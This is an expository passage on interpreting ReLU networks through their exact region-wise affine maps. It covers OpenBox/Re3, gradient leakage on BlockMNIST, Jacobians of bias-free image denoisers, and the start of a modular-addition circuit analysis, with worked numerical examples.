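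Barua and colleagues ask mechanistic questions about how neurons become active and interact, and how information moves from the input through the hidden layers to the decision. Re3 records which units were on, which the map alone does not show, but it does not record what any of those units detects. Barua and colleagues also suggest using activation counts to find units that developers could remove. This is reasonable if a unit is off for every input that matters, but it would be risky to decide from a single input. In the previous section, network B's comparison unit was off at (3, 1), yet without it the network could no longer find the larger of two numbers.

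### What-if questions

Barua and colleagues advertise "exact what-if analysis", in which a developer changes any input value and calculates the new output algebraically. This works only while the gates stay the same. At (1, 2), the four-unit network from the first section has the map y = 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 5 and outputs 4. If x₁ rises to 2, the map and the network both give 7. If x₁ rises to 3, the map gives 10, but the network outputs 21, because units p and s have both switched on. The developer could find the right map at (3, 2) by recomputing the gates, but that means running the network, which gives the answer directly.

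Within the region, the map gives the exact sensitivity of every output to every input and predicts the exact output at every point. The inequalities also show how far an input can move before leaving the region. The nearest boundaries to (1, 2) are the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 2, both at a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the map stays exact for any smaller change to the input.

An exact region map can be what a user needs. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) discusses lenders, who have to show regulators that the variables in a credit model act in the expected direction. The paper describes a network with two hidden layers of five units, trained to predict mortgage default from 55 variables. The training data fell into 62 regions, few enough to plot the coefficients together. The plots for the two most important variables agreed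 with business knowledge: a higher credit score lowered the predicted risk of default, and a larger loan relative to the value of the home raised it. Checking these directions does not require knowing which hidden units produced the coefficients.

### Why exactness is cheap

Barua and colleagues report that Re3 replicates individual predictions without error. Any correct implementation must do so, since the result follows from the algebra. Replicating individual predictions is also a weak test of an explanation. For any input x, a constant function that always returns the network's output at x replicates that prediction without error too, but it assigns zero importance to every input feature. The region map is better than this constant because it remains correct when the input moves within the region, so a useful test would have to move the input.

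The trace of a network's arithmetic, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation, is also exact. For one of Chu and colleagues' ten-unit networks, the trace of a single image consists of 6,292 multiplications, the accompanying additions, ten gate decisions and a softmax. Unlike the map, it includes every intermediate value. A trace would be just as easy to produce if the network used a smooth function instead of ReLU. If exactness were enough to make an explanation mechanistic, researchers would have had mechanistic explanations of every neural network from the start.

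Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the problem using David Marr's three levels of analysis, which describe an information-processing system by the goal of its computation, by the algorithm and representations it uses, or by their physical implementation. The trace explains the network at the level of implementation. Researchers already know nearly everything at that level, but they don't know the algorithm. The region map is much shorter than the trace of a large network, but it doesn't supply the algorithm either.

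Their definition of mechanistic interpretability requires an explanation to concern the model itself rather than a larger system around it, refer to real entities, follow a causal process step by step without gaps, and be falsifiable. Re3 clearly meets the first condition, and its gates are real enough for the second. However, the map goes straight from input to output and omits every step in between. The falsifiability condition is also hard to satisfy, because no experiment could count against a correctly calculated A, whereas a claim like "this unit detects collars" could easily turn out to be false.

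### Do boundary features explain the gates?

The best defense of OpenBox is that the map is only half of the method. The other half is the boundary features, which explain why each gate is on or off for a given input. That is one of the four questions the first section listed for any account, and boundary features explain it in the first of the two senses distinguished there. They provide an inequality on the input for each hidden unit. As long as the gates in earlier layers don't change, the unit is on exactly when the input satisfies its inequality.

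For a unit in the first hidden layer, the boundary features are the unit's own weights. They are the same in every region, and a researcher looking for circuits would probably also start with them. In deeper layers, the boundary features can change between regions. Unit r in the four-unit network has boundary features (1, 1) at (1, 2), where p is off, and (3, −1) at (2, 1), where p is on. In both places, r checks whether 2p + q exceeds 1. The inequality doesn't show this because r's weights have already been multiplied by those of the layer below.

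Length is another problem. The MNIST network from the previous section, with two hidden layers of 256 units, has 512 inequalities per region, each with 784 coefficients and a constant. Explaining the gates for a single image therefore takes 401,920 numbers, more than the 269,322 parameters in the entire network. Removing redundant inequalities may shorten the list, but this isn't guaranteed.

Chu and colleagues interpreted boundary features only in their constrained networks, where the coefficients can't be negative and a unit turns on when an image overlaps enough with a pattern of pixels. In the network for boots and bags, the largest region had two non-redundant inequalities. One pattern looked like a boot and the other like a bag, and both units were on. This explanation is easy to understand, but the region contained 7,988 of the 8,000 training images, so nearly every boot and bag had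 the same explanation for its gates.

Looking at the pattern is also not enough to call such a unit a boot detector. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and transplanting the activation into another input must be able to make the network treat that input as if it had the property. Boundary features bear on the first criterion, but testing the other two requires interventions on hidden units.

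*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses the inequalities that bound a region to answer "why" and "why not" questions. The paper focuses on control policies for autonomous systems, where engineers need assurance that a policy is safe, and lists mechanistic interpretability among its keywords. To explain why the policy chose an action, the algorithm collects the inequalities that define the input's region and adds those that make the chosen action score higher than the alternatives. It then solves a small optimisation problem for each inequality to find the redundant ones, and returns the rest.

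To answer "why not that action?", the algorithm first checks whether the other action could be chosen anywhere in the same region. If so, it returns the comparison between the two scores. If not, it tries flipping one gate, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the other action could be chosen. The explanation is then the set of inequalities that differ between the two regions. In the worst case the search goes through every activation pattern, though Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much sooner in practice.

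Suppose the four-unit network controls a brake and applies it when y exceeds 10. At (1, 2) it doesn't brake, and y can't exceed 10 anywhere in that region. Switching on either p or s makes braking possible, so the algorithm returns whichever it checks first. If it checks p first, the explanation is "because x₁ is not greater than x₂". But the network brakes at (3, 4), where x₁ is still smaller, and doesn't brake at (2, 1.5), where x₁ is greater. The inequality correctly identifies a boundary between two regions, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for braking, and someone who took it as the cause would make the wrong prediction at both points.

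Woods and colleagues also call the explanations "arguably not very satisfying", because each neuron adds a constraint and each constraint involves all the inputs. Listing a region's corners instead would give a range for each input, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They suggest using sparser networks or fewer input dimensions, which is close to the remedy Chu and colleagues chose.

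### Merging the regions

The network with ten hidden units had a few dozen regions. Sudjianto and colleagues trained one with 160, in four layers of 40, on about 7,900 rows of a public credit dataset from the scoring company FICO. Those rows fell into 7,423 regions, and in 98.2 per cent of the regions every row had the same outcome, often because there was only one row. OpenBox guarantees that inputs in the same region share an interpretation, but this is of little use here because most regions contain only one row. Sudjianto and colleagues consider the maps of such small regions an unreliable guide to the data, even though each map describes the network exactly within its region.

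Their solution was to group neighbouring regions with similar maps and fit a new linear model to each group. On the FICO data, this left a single group in one run and an average of 1.55 groups over 100 repetitions. The merged models ranked customers slightly better than the network did, with an average AUC of 0.805 against 0.800. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) So logistic regression was sufficient for this problem, which would have been hard to discover from thousands of exact maps. On an artificial dataset of two concentric circles, however, merging lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872.

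In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) also argue that the exact partition can be too fine-grained to interpret, since a trained network may have a different activation pattern for nearly every input. They cite Re3 as a way to compute the exact maps, but their own method first trains a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original. It then clusters the student's activation patterns into between 10 and 150 "regimes" and fits a linear model in each. They also train a separate linear classifier to predict the regime from the input, and offer it as an explanation of why the input belongs there.

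Some of the regimes are easy to recognise. On MNIST, one contains formally written 1s, another contains strongly slanted 1s, and a third contains 1s made of a thin upright stroke. This suggests that activation patterns carry information about the input that a single region's map does not show. The classifier that explains the regimes recovers them almost perfectly on four of the six datasets, but it does much worse on California house prices, where there are 150 regimes.

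REALM gives up exactness. When predicting hourly bicycle rentals, it had a root-mean-square error of 142 bicycles, compared with 90 for the student network and 203 for a single sparse linear model. Cheng and colleagues fitted the individual linear models with a penalty that favours zero coefficients, but the model for the largest MNIST regime still used about 2,290 of 2,304 inputs. For images, those inputs are the outputs of a convolutional layer, which the linear models do not explain. Because the regimes come from the student's gates, they do not predict what would happen if someone silenced a unit in the original network.

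## BlockMNIST: exact gradients that mark irrelevant parts of the image

Nobody knows which pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image a network used, so when OpenBox's decision features highlight the heel of a boot, a reader can only judge whether the heel seems a sensible choice. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested an assumption behind many saliency maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They designed the test images themselves, so they knew which parts were relevant to the label. In a ReLU network the gradient of a class score is a row of the region's affine map, so their test applies to decision features too.

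### A digit and a meaningless patch

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two 28 × 28 blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, which determines the image's class. The null block contains a square patch of straight lines, whatever the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network and ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. Both classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. Setting the whole null block to zero changed almost none of the predictions, so the digit alone decided the class. The gradients still marked both blocks.

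The proposed explanation was "feature leakage", in which the gradient highlights both where the digit is in this image and where it is in other images. To test this, Shah and colleagues made a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. Networks trained on it had gradients that marked the digit and largely ignored the patch. The patch was the same as before, so its lines cannot explain why the earlier gradients marked it. Leakage also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten. Gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, so the leakage was not left over from the random starting weights.

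Convolutional networks can learn to depend on where a digit appears. Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always at the top, were right only about 55 per cent of the time when the digit was moved to the bottom.

### Why the gradient leaks

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task. An input is a row of d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains a fixed vector multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The last d/2 blocks never contain this vector, and every block contains a little noise. The network has one hidden layer. In the limit of infinite width, if gradient descent converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes the score on the hardest example as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights.

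By the theorem, if the noise is below 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, for every input, has the same non-zero size on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the last d/2. The gradient therefore separates blocks that sometimes matter from blocks that never do, but it doesn't show which block carries the signal in a given input.

The classifier in the proof needs only two distinct hidden units. Suppose there are ten blocks of one number each, the signal is +1 or −1, and the noise is at most 0.008. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅. Up to a constant factor, the network is

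```
y = ReLU(s + 0.96) − ReLU(0.96 − s)
```

Ignoring the noise, take an input with 1 in block 3 and 0 everywhere else. Then s = 1, the first unit is on, the second is off, and the output is 1.96. The leakage arises as follows:

1. Each active unit adds its input weights, multiplied by its output weight, to the gradient. Units that are off add nothing.
2. These weights are the same whichever input turned the unit on.
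3. The first unit has a weight of 1 on all five blocks, so that it turns on wherever a positive signal appears.
4. The gradient is therefore 1 on all five blocks, although four of them are empty.

Moving the signal to block 5 turns on the same unit and gives the same gradient. A negative signal turns on the second unit instead, which changes the affine map from s + 0.96 to s − 0.96 but leaves the gradient the same. In a larger network, the gradient is a sum over many active units. An empty block has a gradient of zero only if every unit that takes input from it is off or the active units' contributions cancel.

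A rough calculation shows why training would favour a unit that adds up the blocks. If the squares of a unit's input weights must sum to 1, a unit that reads one block contributes 1 to a fifth of the positive examples, or 0.2 on average across all of them. A unit that reads all five blocks equally contributes 1/√5, or about 0.45, to every positive example.

The theorem guarantees that a leaking max-margin classifier exists, but training may not always find it. In an experiment with ten one-number blocks and 10,000 hidden units, Shah and colleagues found equal gradients on all five signal positions. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for finite networks and finite training time. The data form k clusters with mutually perpendicular centres, divided into two classes of several clusters each. Gradient descent gives every hidden unit approximately the average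 of its class's cluster centres, even though a network with one unit per cluster would withstand perturbations about √k times larger. When the training labels identified the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent learned separate detectors. The proof covers training only the first layer and assumes far more input dimensions than clusters, but weights added to a pretrained ResNet18 showed the same contrast on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

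### A correct derivative and a wrong reading

These gradients are correct derivatives. In the two-unit network, raising the empty block 1 from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. But a large gradient entry is not evidence that the network used what was in that part of the image. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient describes counterfactual changes, such as a digit appearing in the null block, and that this seems natural in hindsight. They object that people usually consult a saliency map to find out which parts of the given image mattered.

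In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also found leakage on BlockMNIST, using integrated gradients, and edited the network's weights to reduce it. Their leakage score fell from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy hardly changed. They define leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative parts of the image, but zeroing the null block in the earlier test left almost every prediction unchanged, which is evidence against that interpretation.

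A mechanistic account would have to say which units respond to which blocks. Compare the two-unit network with one that has separate detectors:

```
y = sum over blocks 1 to 5 of  ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)
```

Here each block has one unit that detects +1 and another that detects −1. With 1 in block 3, only one of the ten detectors turns on, the positive one for block 3, and the output is 2. That activation pattern completely explains the output, and an intervention can test the explanation. Silencing the detector reduces the output to 0, but has no effect when the signal is in block 5. In the two-unit network, silencing the first unit removes the response to a positive signal in any of the five blocks, so it would be false to explain that network's output by a detector for block 3.

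In the second network, the gradient agrees with the detector account only because the other detectors are off. It would not agree if they were always on, as in a third network that sums ReLU(xᵢ + 2) − 2 over the same five blocks. For the same input, the unit for block 3 has the value 3 and the other four have the value 2, so the activations show where the signal is. The gradient is 1 on all five blocks, as in the two-unit network, because it depends only on the weights and on which units are on.

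### DiffROAR and adversarial training

Ordinary photographs have no known null block, so Shah and colleagues used an indirect measure called DiffROAR. They rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score. They then make two copies of the dataset, one keeping only the top k per cent of pixels and the other only the bottom k per cent, with all other pixels set to zero. They train a new network of the same architecture on each copy. DiffROAR is the test accuracy of the network trained on the top pixels minus that of the network trained on the bottom pixels. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful for classification.

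DiffROAR was positive for a fully connected network trained on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but on Fashion-MNIST it was mostly no better than for a random ranking. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a ten-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection, it was negative whenever k was below about 40. Leakage could make a ranking uninformative, but it does not obviously explain a ranking worse than random.

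DiffROAR assumes that the retrained networks rely on the same features as the original network, which may not be true. It also fails when every pixel carries the same information, because then no ranking is better than another. Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST partly because of these weaknesses.

Adversarial training gave much better results. In this method, a network trains on images that an attacker has altered, within a fixed limit, to cause as many errors as possible. After this training, DiffROAR was positive on all four datasets and increased with the limit. With 20 per cent of pixels kept, standard DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11 networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, compared with about 15 after adversarial training. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit.

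A possible reason is that the detector network withstands an attack that the two-unit network does not. If an attacker lowers every block by 0.35, s falls from 1 to −0.75 and the two-unit network's output falls from 1.96 to −1.5, which gives the wrong class. The detector network's output falls from 2 to 0.75, which still gives the right class. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to this detector network when the limit is close to 0.5, and they prove that its gradient points only to the signal block. In the networks they trained, units that responded mainly to one block had the largest output weights, and most biases were negative, as expected under the conjecture.

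*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general theory for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It analyses a close variant of adversarial training in which the attacker can change each pixel by a limited amount. As the network and the dataset grow and the limit shrinks, training selects a classifier that has the lowest possible loss and keeps both the sum of the gradient's absolute entries and a measure of complexity small. Keeping the sum small favours gradients with many zeros. In the example, the sum is 5 for the two-unit network and 3 for the detector network, although their outputs are almost equal. Adversarial training also produced sparser gradients in experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

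However, Lunk and colleagues found no increase in sparsity when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change. The main BlockMNIST experiments used that kind of limit and still removed the leakage, so sparsity can't be the full explanation. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) offers another explanation, that a network's gradients look meaningful when the network is more robust to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. This fits BlockMNIST, where adding a second digit would produce an image that never occurs in the data.

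Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, also blame the network rather than the attribution method. They retrain it so that erasing irrelevant regions doesn't change its output. They tested this on chest X-rays with an artificial noise patch that identified the healthy class. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the patch and the original network's top gradient pixels was only 0.017. The new method's maps scored 0.821, and the retrained network agreed with the original on practically every prediction.

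These are good reasons to train networks differently, but doing so produces a different network, as Chu and colleagues' constrained training does. Retraining can put detectors in place of units that add up blocks while preserving nearly all predictions. The new gradients would then reflect a computation that the original network did not perform.

### Multiplying by the input

Another reply is that a gradient measures sensitivity, and that multiplying it by the input gives each pixel's contribution. The same product gives each pixel's share of an affine map's output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives the product, apart from a remainder, from a few general requirements on attributions for sufficiently smooth models. In the two-unit network, the product correctly assigns 1 to block 3 and 0 to the empty blocks. *Null importance* (2026) also reports clearer maps on MNIST,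 because multiplication reduces the weight of pixels close to zero.

The null block in BlockMNIST contains bright lines, though, and where one overlaps a pixel with a large gradient, the product of gradient and input is also large. Shah and colleagues tested five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input, and all five marked the null block. Some of this attribution may be accurate, since the patch could shift the score slightly without changing the predicted class.

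Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the result depend on how the image is encoded. Suppose we invert the image in the two-unit example, replacing every x with 1 − x, and adjust the weights and biases so that the output stays the same. The signal in block 3 becomes 0 and the four empty blocks become 1. The gradient is now −1 on all five blocks, so the block with the signal contributes 0 and each empty block contributes −1.

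In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of reversal in trained networks. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs, either mostly to the dogs, so that it was informative, or equally often to both. Networks trained on the informative version did use the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the class. Yet the importance that five attribution methods gave the watermark depended much more on whether the test image contained one, which explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation, than on whether it was informative, which explained at most 3 per cent. When Clark and colleagues inverted the brightness scale and trained new networks, classification accuracy was about the same, but two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. So did integrated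 gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks.

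## Image denoisers: a case where the exact map is informative

Multiplying a gradient by the input gave unreliable results for classifiers but has worked much better for image denoisers, networks that take a noisy picture and return a cleaner one. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) trained denoisers whose entire output equals this product, and used the exact map to find out how the networks remove noise. Their results are probably the best evidence that such a map can be informative.

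### Removing the bias terms

Mohan and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a clean image x and trained convolutional networks to recover x from the noisy image y. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so σ = 10 adds light grain and σ = 90 hides most of the detail. A ReLU network's output is Ay + b, where A has one row per output pixel and one column per input pixel. In ordinary networks, b was small at the noise levels used in training but grew very rapidly above them, where denoising also became much worse.

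They therefore removed every additive constant from the networks. This makes b zero, and multiplying the image by a positive number α no longer changes any gate:

```
f(y)  = A y
f(αy) = α f(y)
```

They compared four architectures with and without biases: DnCNN, which has 20 convolutional layers; a recurrent network; a UNet, which processes the image at several resolutions; and a simplified DenseNet, with many connections that skip layers. They trained the networks on 400 photographs and tested them on 68 others. When trained only on noise with σ between 0 and 10, the DnCNN with biases did badly at σ = 90, while the bias-free version performed about as well as the best denoisers of the time. The other architectures showed the same contrast.

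The scaling property explains part of this. Dividing an image with σ = 90 by nine reduces the noise to 10, which is within the training range, and multiplying the network's output by nine then gives its output for the original image. But the division also reduces the image's contrast to a ninth, and it isn't obvious why the network should work on such faint images. Mohan and colleagues say they have shown that bias prevents generalization but not fully explained how the bias-free networks achieve it.

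### Filters and subspaces

Each row of A holds the weights that combine the noisy pixels into one output pixel. These weights form a filter, which one can display as an image. The filters average over a wide neighbourhood in smooth areas, and mostly over pixels on the same side near an edge. The weights in each filter sum to about one, although some are negative. As the noise increases, they spread over a larger area. The Wiener filter, a classical linear method, also widens with noise, but it applies the same weights everywhere in the image.

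Removing the biases doesn't guarantee that the weights sum to one. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) adds a wrapper that guarantees this and makes the filters exact even for SwinIR, a transformer-based denoiser.

Mohan and colleagues also analysed A as a whole using its singular value decomposition, which writes the output as

```
A y = s₁(v₁ᵀy)u₁ + s₂(v₂ᵀy)u₂ + ...
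```

Each term takes the image's component along a pattern vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value sᵢ, and adds that multiple of a pattern uᵢ to the output. For ten natural images of 40 × 40 pixels with σ = 50, most of the 1,600 singular values were close to zero. For the rest, uᵢ and vᵢ were nearly the same pattern. The network therefore approximately projected the image onto a low-dimensional subspace and shrank everything outside it. It kept patterns that resembled features of the clean image and discarded ones that looked like noise.

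The sum of the squared singular values, d, serves as an effective dimension for this subspace. It fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level, σ. The clean image lay almost entirely inside the subspace at every noise level from 10 to 100. The subspaces were also nested, with those for low noise containing more than 95 per cent of the axes of those for high noise.

These measurements predict how well the network should perform. If A passes the clean image through unchanged, the remaining error is the noise that gets through, which has a total variance of σ²d. Since d is proportional to 1/σ, the squared error should be proportional to σ. Multiplying σ by ten should therefore multiply the squared error by ten, whereas projection onto a fixed subspace would multiply it by a hundred. The networks' measured performance fitted the prediction. The algebra does not guarantee this agreement,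 because it treats A as fixed, while every new sample of noise changes some of the gates.

### Which subspace, and why

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, asked what determines the subspace. They studied the denoisers used in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and denoising it repeatedly.

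The denoiser with the smallest average squared error returns the mean of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image y, weighted by their probability given y. Its Jacobian is the covariance matrix of those images divided by σ². The denoiser should therefore preserve the directions in which the clean image could still vary and suppress the rest. Suppose a clean image has a coefficient c along some pattern. If c were known, the best factor for scaling the noisy coefficient would be c²/(c² + σ²). For c = 30, this is 0.9 when σ is 10 but only 0.1 when σ is 90. Weaker patterns drop out first as the noise grows, which would partly explain why the dimension falls and why the subspaces are nested.

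The formula does not specify which patterns the network uses. In a UNet trained on 100,000 photographs of faces, Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the patterns were waves running along contours and across smooth areas, and that they were finer for smaller eigenvalues. They call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces generated nearly identical images from the same starting noise, so the patterns are unlikely to be artifacts of particular training images.

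Synthetic images helped to separate the network's biases from what the task requires. Mathematicians already knew that patterns of this kind are close to optimal for smooth regions with smooth borders. On such images, the networks' error fell at about the best possible rate as the noise decreased. A second dataset contained disks that varied only in horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness, and background brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five directions. The network kept those five but also kept harmonic patterns along the disk's edge and in the background, which let extra noise through. It also did much worse on faces when every image's pixels were shuffled in the same random way, which removes the contours.

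The disks are the most persuasive case because the network used harmonic patterns even though they made its performance worse. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that convolutions produce these patterns and that interactions with the ReLUs fit them to the image. They don't show how this happens, and they don't define the class of bases precisely.

Later work limits the account to convolutional networks. In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) found harmonic bases in a UNet but not in a diffusion transformer, although the transformer generalized better with equal computation and 1,000 or 10,000 training images. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) likewise supports harmonic bases for convolutional networks but not for transformers. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) cites evidence that denoisers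 rely on nearby pixels mainly because of correlations in the training data. But the data alone can't explain the harmonic patterns, since An and colleagues saw them in only one of the two architectures.

### Why the maps are readable here

A denoiser's input and output are both images on the same grid, so each row of A can be viewed as a picture, centred on the pixel it helps to compute. Researchers have since extended the method to language models, which lack this advantage. Denoising is also close to linear filtering, which engineers have studied for decades, so they could recognise an averaging filter or a projection.

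The Jacobian also measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, which is what we want to know about a denoiser because it should respond to some changes and ignore others. On BlockMNIST, people wanted to know which block had determined the class, and this sensitivity was a poor guide to that.

Most importantly, these findings are regularities across many maps. Unlike a single map, a claim about what many maps have in common can turn out to be false, as the claim about harmonic bases did when An and colleagues tested it on a transformer. Such claims can also be tested against evidence from outside the maps. In *Unsupervised Deep Video Denoising* (2020), a bias-free network combined five frames to clean the middle one, and its filters shifted from frame to frame to follow a moving skier. The shifts gave estimates of motion similar to those a dedicated algorithm obtained from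 the clean video, although the network had trained only on noisy video and was given no information about motion.

*Deep Denoising For Scientific Discovery* (2020) found that a denoiser for electron-microscope images gave substantial weight to distant atoms as well as to nearby pixels. This makes sense because atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern. Enlarging the network's field of view from 45 × 45 to 221 × 221 pixels also cut the squared error on these images by a factor of about 3.6, with only a modest increase in parameters. A similar enlargement made almost no difference for ordinary photographs.

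The sum of each row of the Jacobian can reveal parts of an image that a diffusion model has copied from its training data. If a denoiser averages nearby pixels, a small uniform increase in input brightness raises the output by the same amount, and the row sums to one. If it reproduces a stored value regardless of the input, the row sums to zero. Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, tested this on a diffusion transformer after adding a watermark to a tenth of its training images. The median row sum was 0.97 in ordinary images and 0.48 inside reproduced watermarks. The method does not require a bias-free network, so the Jacobian here describes only local sensitivity. It still locates the copied region, but it doesn't show which weights store the copy.

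Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) compared three pretrained diffusion transformers in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*. The models that generated better images had larger leading Jacobian eigenvalues, even where their denoising errors were nearly indistinguishable. Training that strengthened the response along the leading directions then improved the generated images, which suggests that the relationship is more than a coincidence.

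### What selects the filter

None of this explains how a network detects the edge or texture that determines which filter it uses. Consider a bias-free denoiser that estimates the middle one of three neighbouring pixels, l, c and r:

```
u = ReLU(l + c − 2r)
estimate of c = (l + c + r)/3 + u/6
```

If r is darker than the average of the other two, u is on and the filter is (½, ½, 0). Otherwise u is off and the filter is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). At (8, 10, 3) the output is 9, and the filter correctly gives r a weight of zero, since raising r from 3 to 4 doesn't change the output. But the weight is zero only because r is darker than the average of the other two. The gate of u makes that comparison, and the Jacobian holds the gate fixed.

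Collecting more filters would not reveal the unit either, because a different unit can produce the same function, as in the two earlier networks that find the larger of two numbers. Here, (l + c)/2 + ReLU(2r − l − c)/6 has the same filter as the network above for every input, but its unit detects that r is bright. DnCNN has well over a million gates for a 40 × 40 image, and most depend on gates in earlier layers.

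Mohan and colleagues call their own interpretations "very local". In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) say that Jacobian analyses have shown which features denoisers learn but not how those features arise from the activity of individual units. Kadkhodaie is an author of both papers, so this criticism comes partly from a researcher who has used such analyses.

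Yun and colleagues built a simpler denoiser in which they could trace this. Its units represent small image features, mostly short edges, and influence one another through learned connections until their activity settles. The Jacobian then splits into steps:

1. A change in the pixels produces a change in the units whose features match it.
2. Gates block the change in units that are off.
3. The learned connections spread what remains to other active units.
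4. The units' features turn the result back into pixels.

After training on natural scenes, units whose edges lined up excited one another. A change at one point on a contour therefore spreads along it, which explains why the Jacobian's leading patterns follow the contour. In a version trained on faces, about 30 per cent of the units had almost no direct connection to the pixels. Their activity produced no visible image, but removing their interactions badly damaged denoising at high noise. The model performed about as well as a UNet with the same number of parameters, but it is a different network, and Yun and colleagues only conjecture that a standard denoiser works in a similar way.

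Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) examined the channel activity inside a standard UNet instead, in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*. (A channel is a set of units that apply the same weights at different positions.) In the first half of the network, activity spread over more channels. In the middle block it became sparse, which suggests that the network starts to suppress noise there. Some of that block's 512 channels responded to most images, while others responded to only a few, such as dog faces, birds on branches or repeating lattices. When the generation process forced the channels' average activities to match those of a chosen photograph, the new images resembled it in layout and detail. This is evidence that the channels carry information the network uses, but it doesn't show which of them switch a pixel's filter when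 an edge is nearby. To find out, a researcher could silence individual channels and record how the rows of A change.

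## Modular addition: a ReLU network whose answer is carried by its gates

Researchers have traced how the gates help compute the answer in ReLU networks trained on modular addition, but nobody has yet traced how the gates of a standard image denoiser select a filter. In the modular addition networks, the gates do a part of the computation that a local affine map doesn't explain, because the map is calculated with the gates already fixed.

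In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers, x and y, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to return the remainder when x + y is divided by p. With p = 23, the pair (3, 5) gives 8 and the pair (20, 5) gives 2. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the number's own position and 0 everywhere else. This encoding doesn't represent size or order, so the vector for 3 is as far from the vector for 4 as from the vector for 17. The network computes a score for each candidate answer c and returns the one with the highest score.

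A single affine function can't solve this task. With one-hot inputs, its score for c would be a contribution from x, plus a contribution from y, plus a constant. If we add up the scores of the correct answers, x + y, over all pairs, each answer occurs exactly once with each value of x and exactly once with each value of y. The same is true of the wrong answers x + y + 1, so the two totals are equal, and the correct answer can't score higher for every pair. A ReLU network that solves the task therefore can't use the same gates for every pair.

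### Midpoints on a circle

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and no biases on all 529 pairs for p = 23. After training, the weights of every unit followed the same pattern, up to scale:

```
input weight for the number j:     cos(ωj + φ)
output weight for the answer c:    cos(ωc + 2φ)
```

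Each unit has one frequency, ω = 2πk/23 for some whole number k from 1 to 11, and one phase, φ. Each unit's output phase is twice its input phase. All 11 frequencies occurred, and units that shared a frequency had phases spread almost evenly around the circle.

To see what such units compute, take k = 1 and place the numbers 0 to 22 around a circle, with j at the angle ωj. The weighted sum that a unit receives for the pair (x, y) is

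```
z = cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 cos d · cos(s + φ)

s = ω(x + y)/2        d = ω(x − y)/2
```

The angle s points to the midpoint between the two numbers, which for 3 and 5 is the position of 4. The factor cos d depends on how far apart the numbers are and is the same for every unit. If cos d is positive, a unit is on exactly when cos(s + φ) is positive, which selects the half of the units whose phases lie within a quarter turn of −s. The gates therefore encode the midpoint, an easily understood property of the input that also explains why a given unit is on. Doubling the midpoint gives the sum, 2 × 4 = 8, and the doubled phases in the output weights do this doubling.

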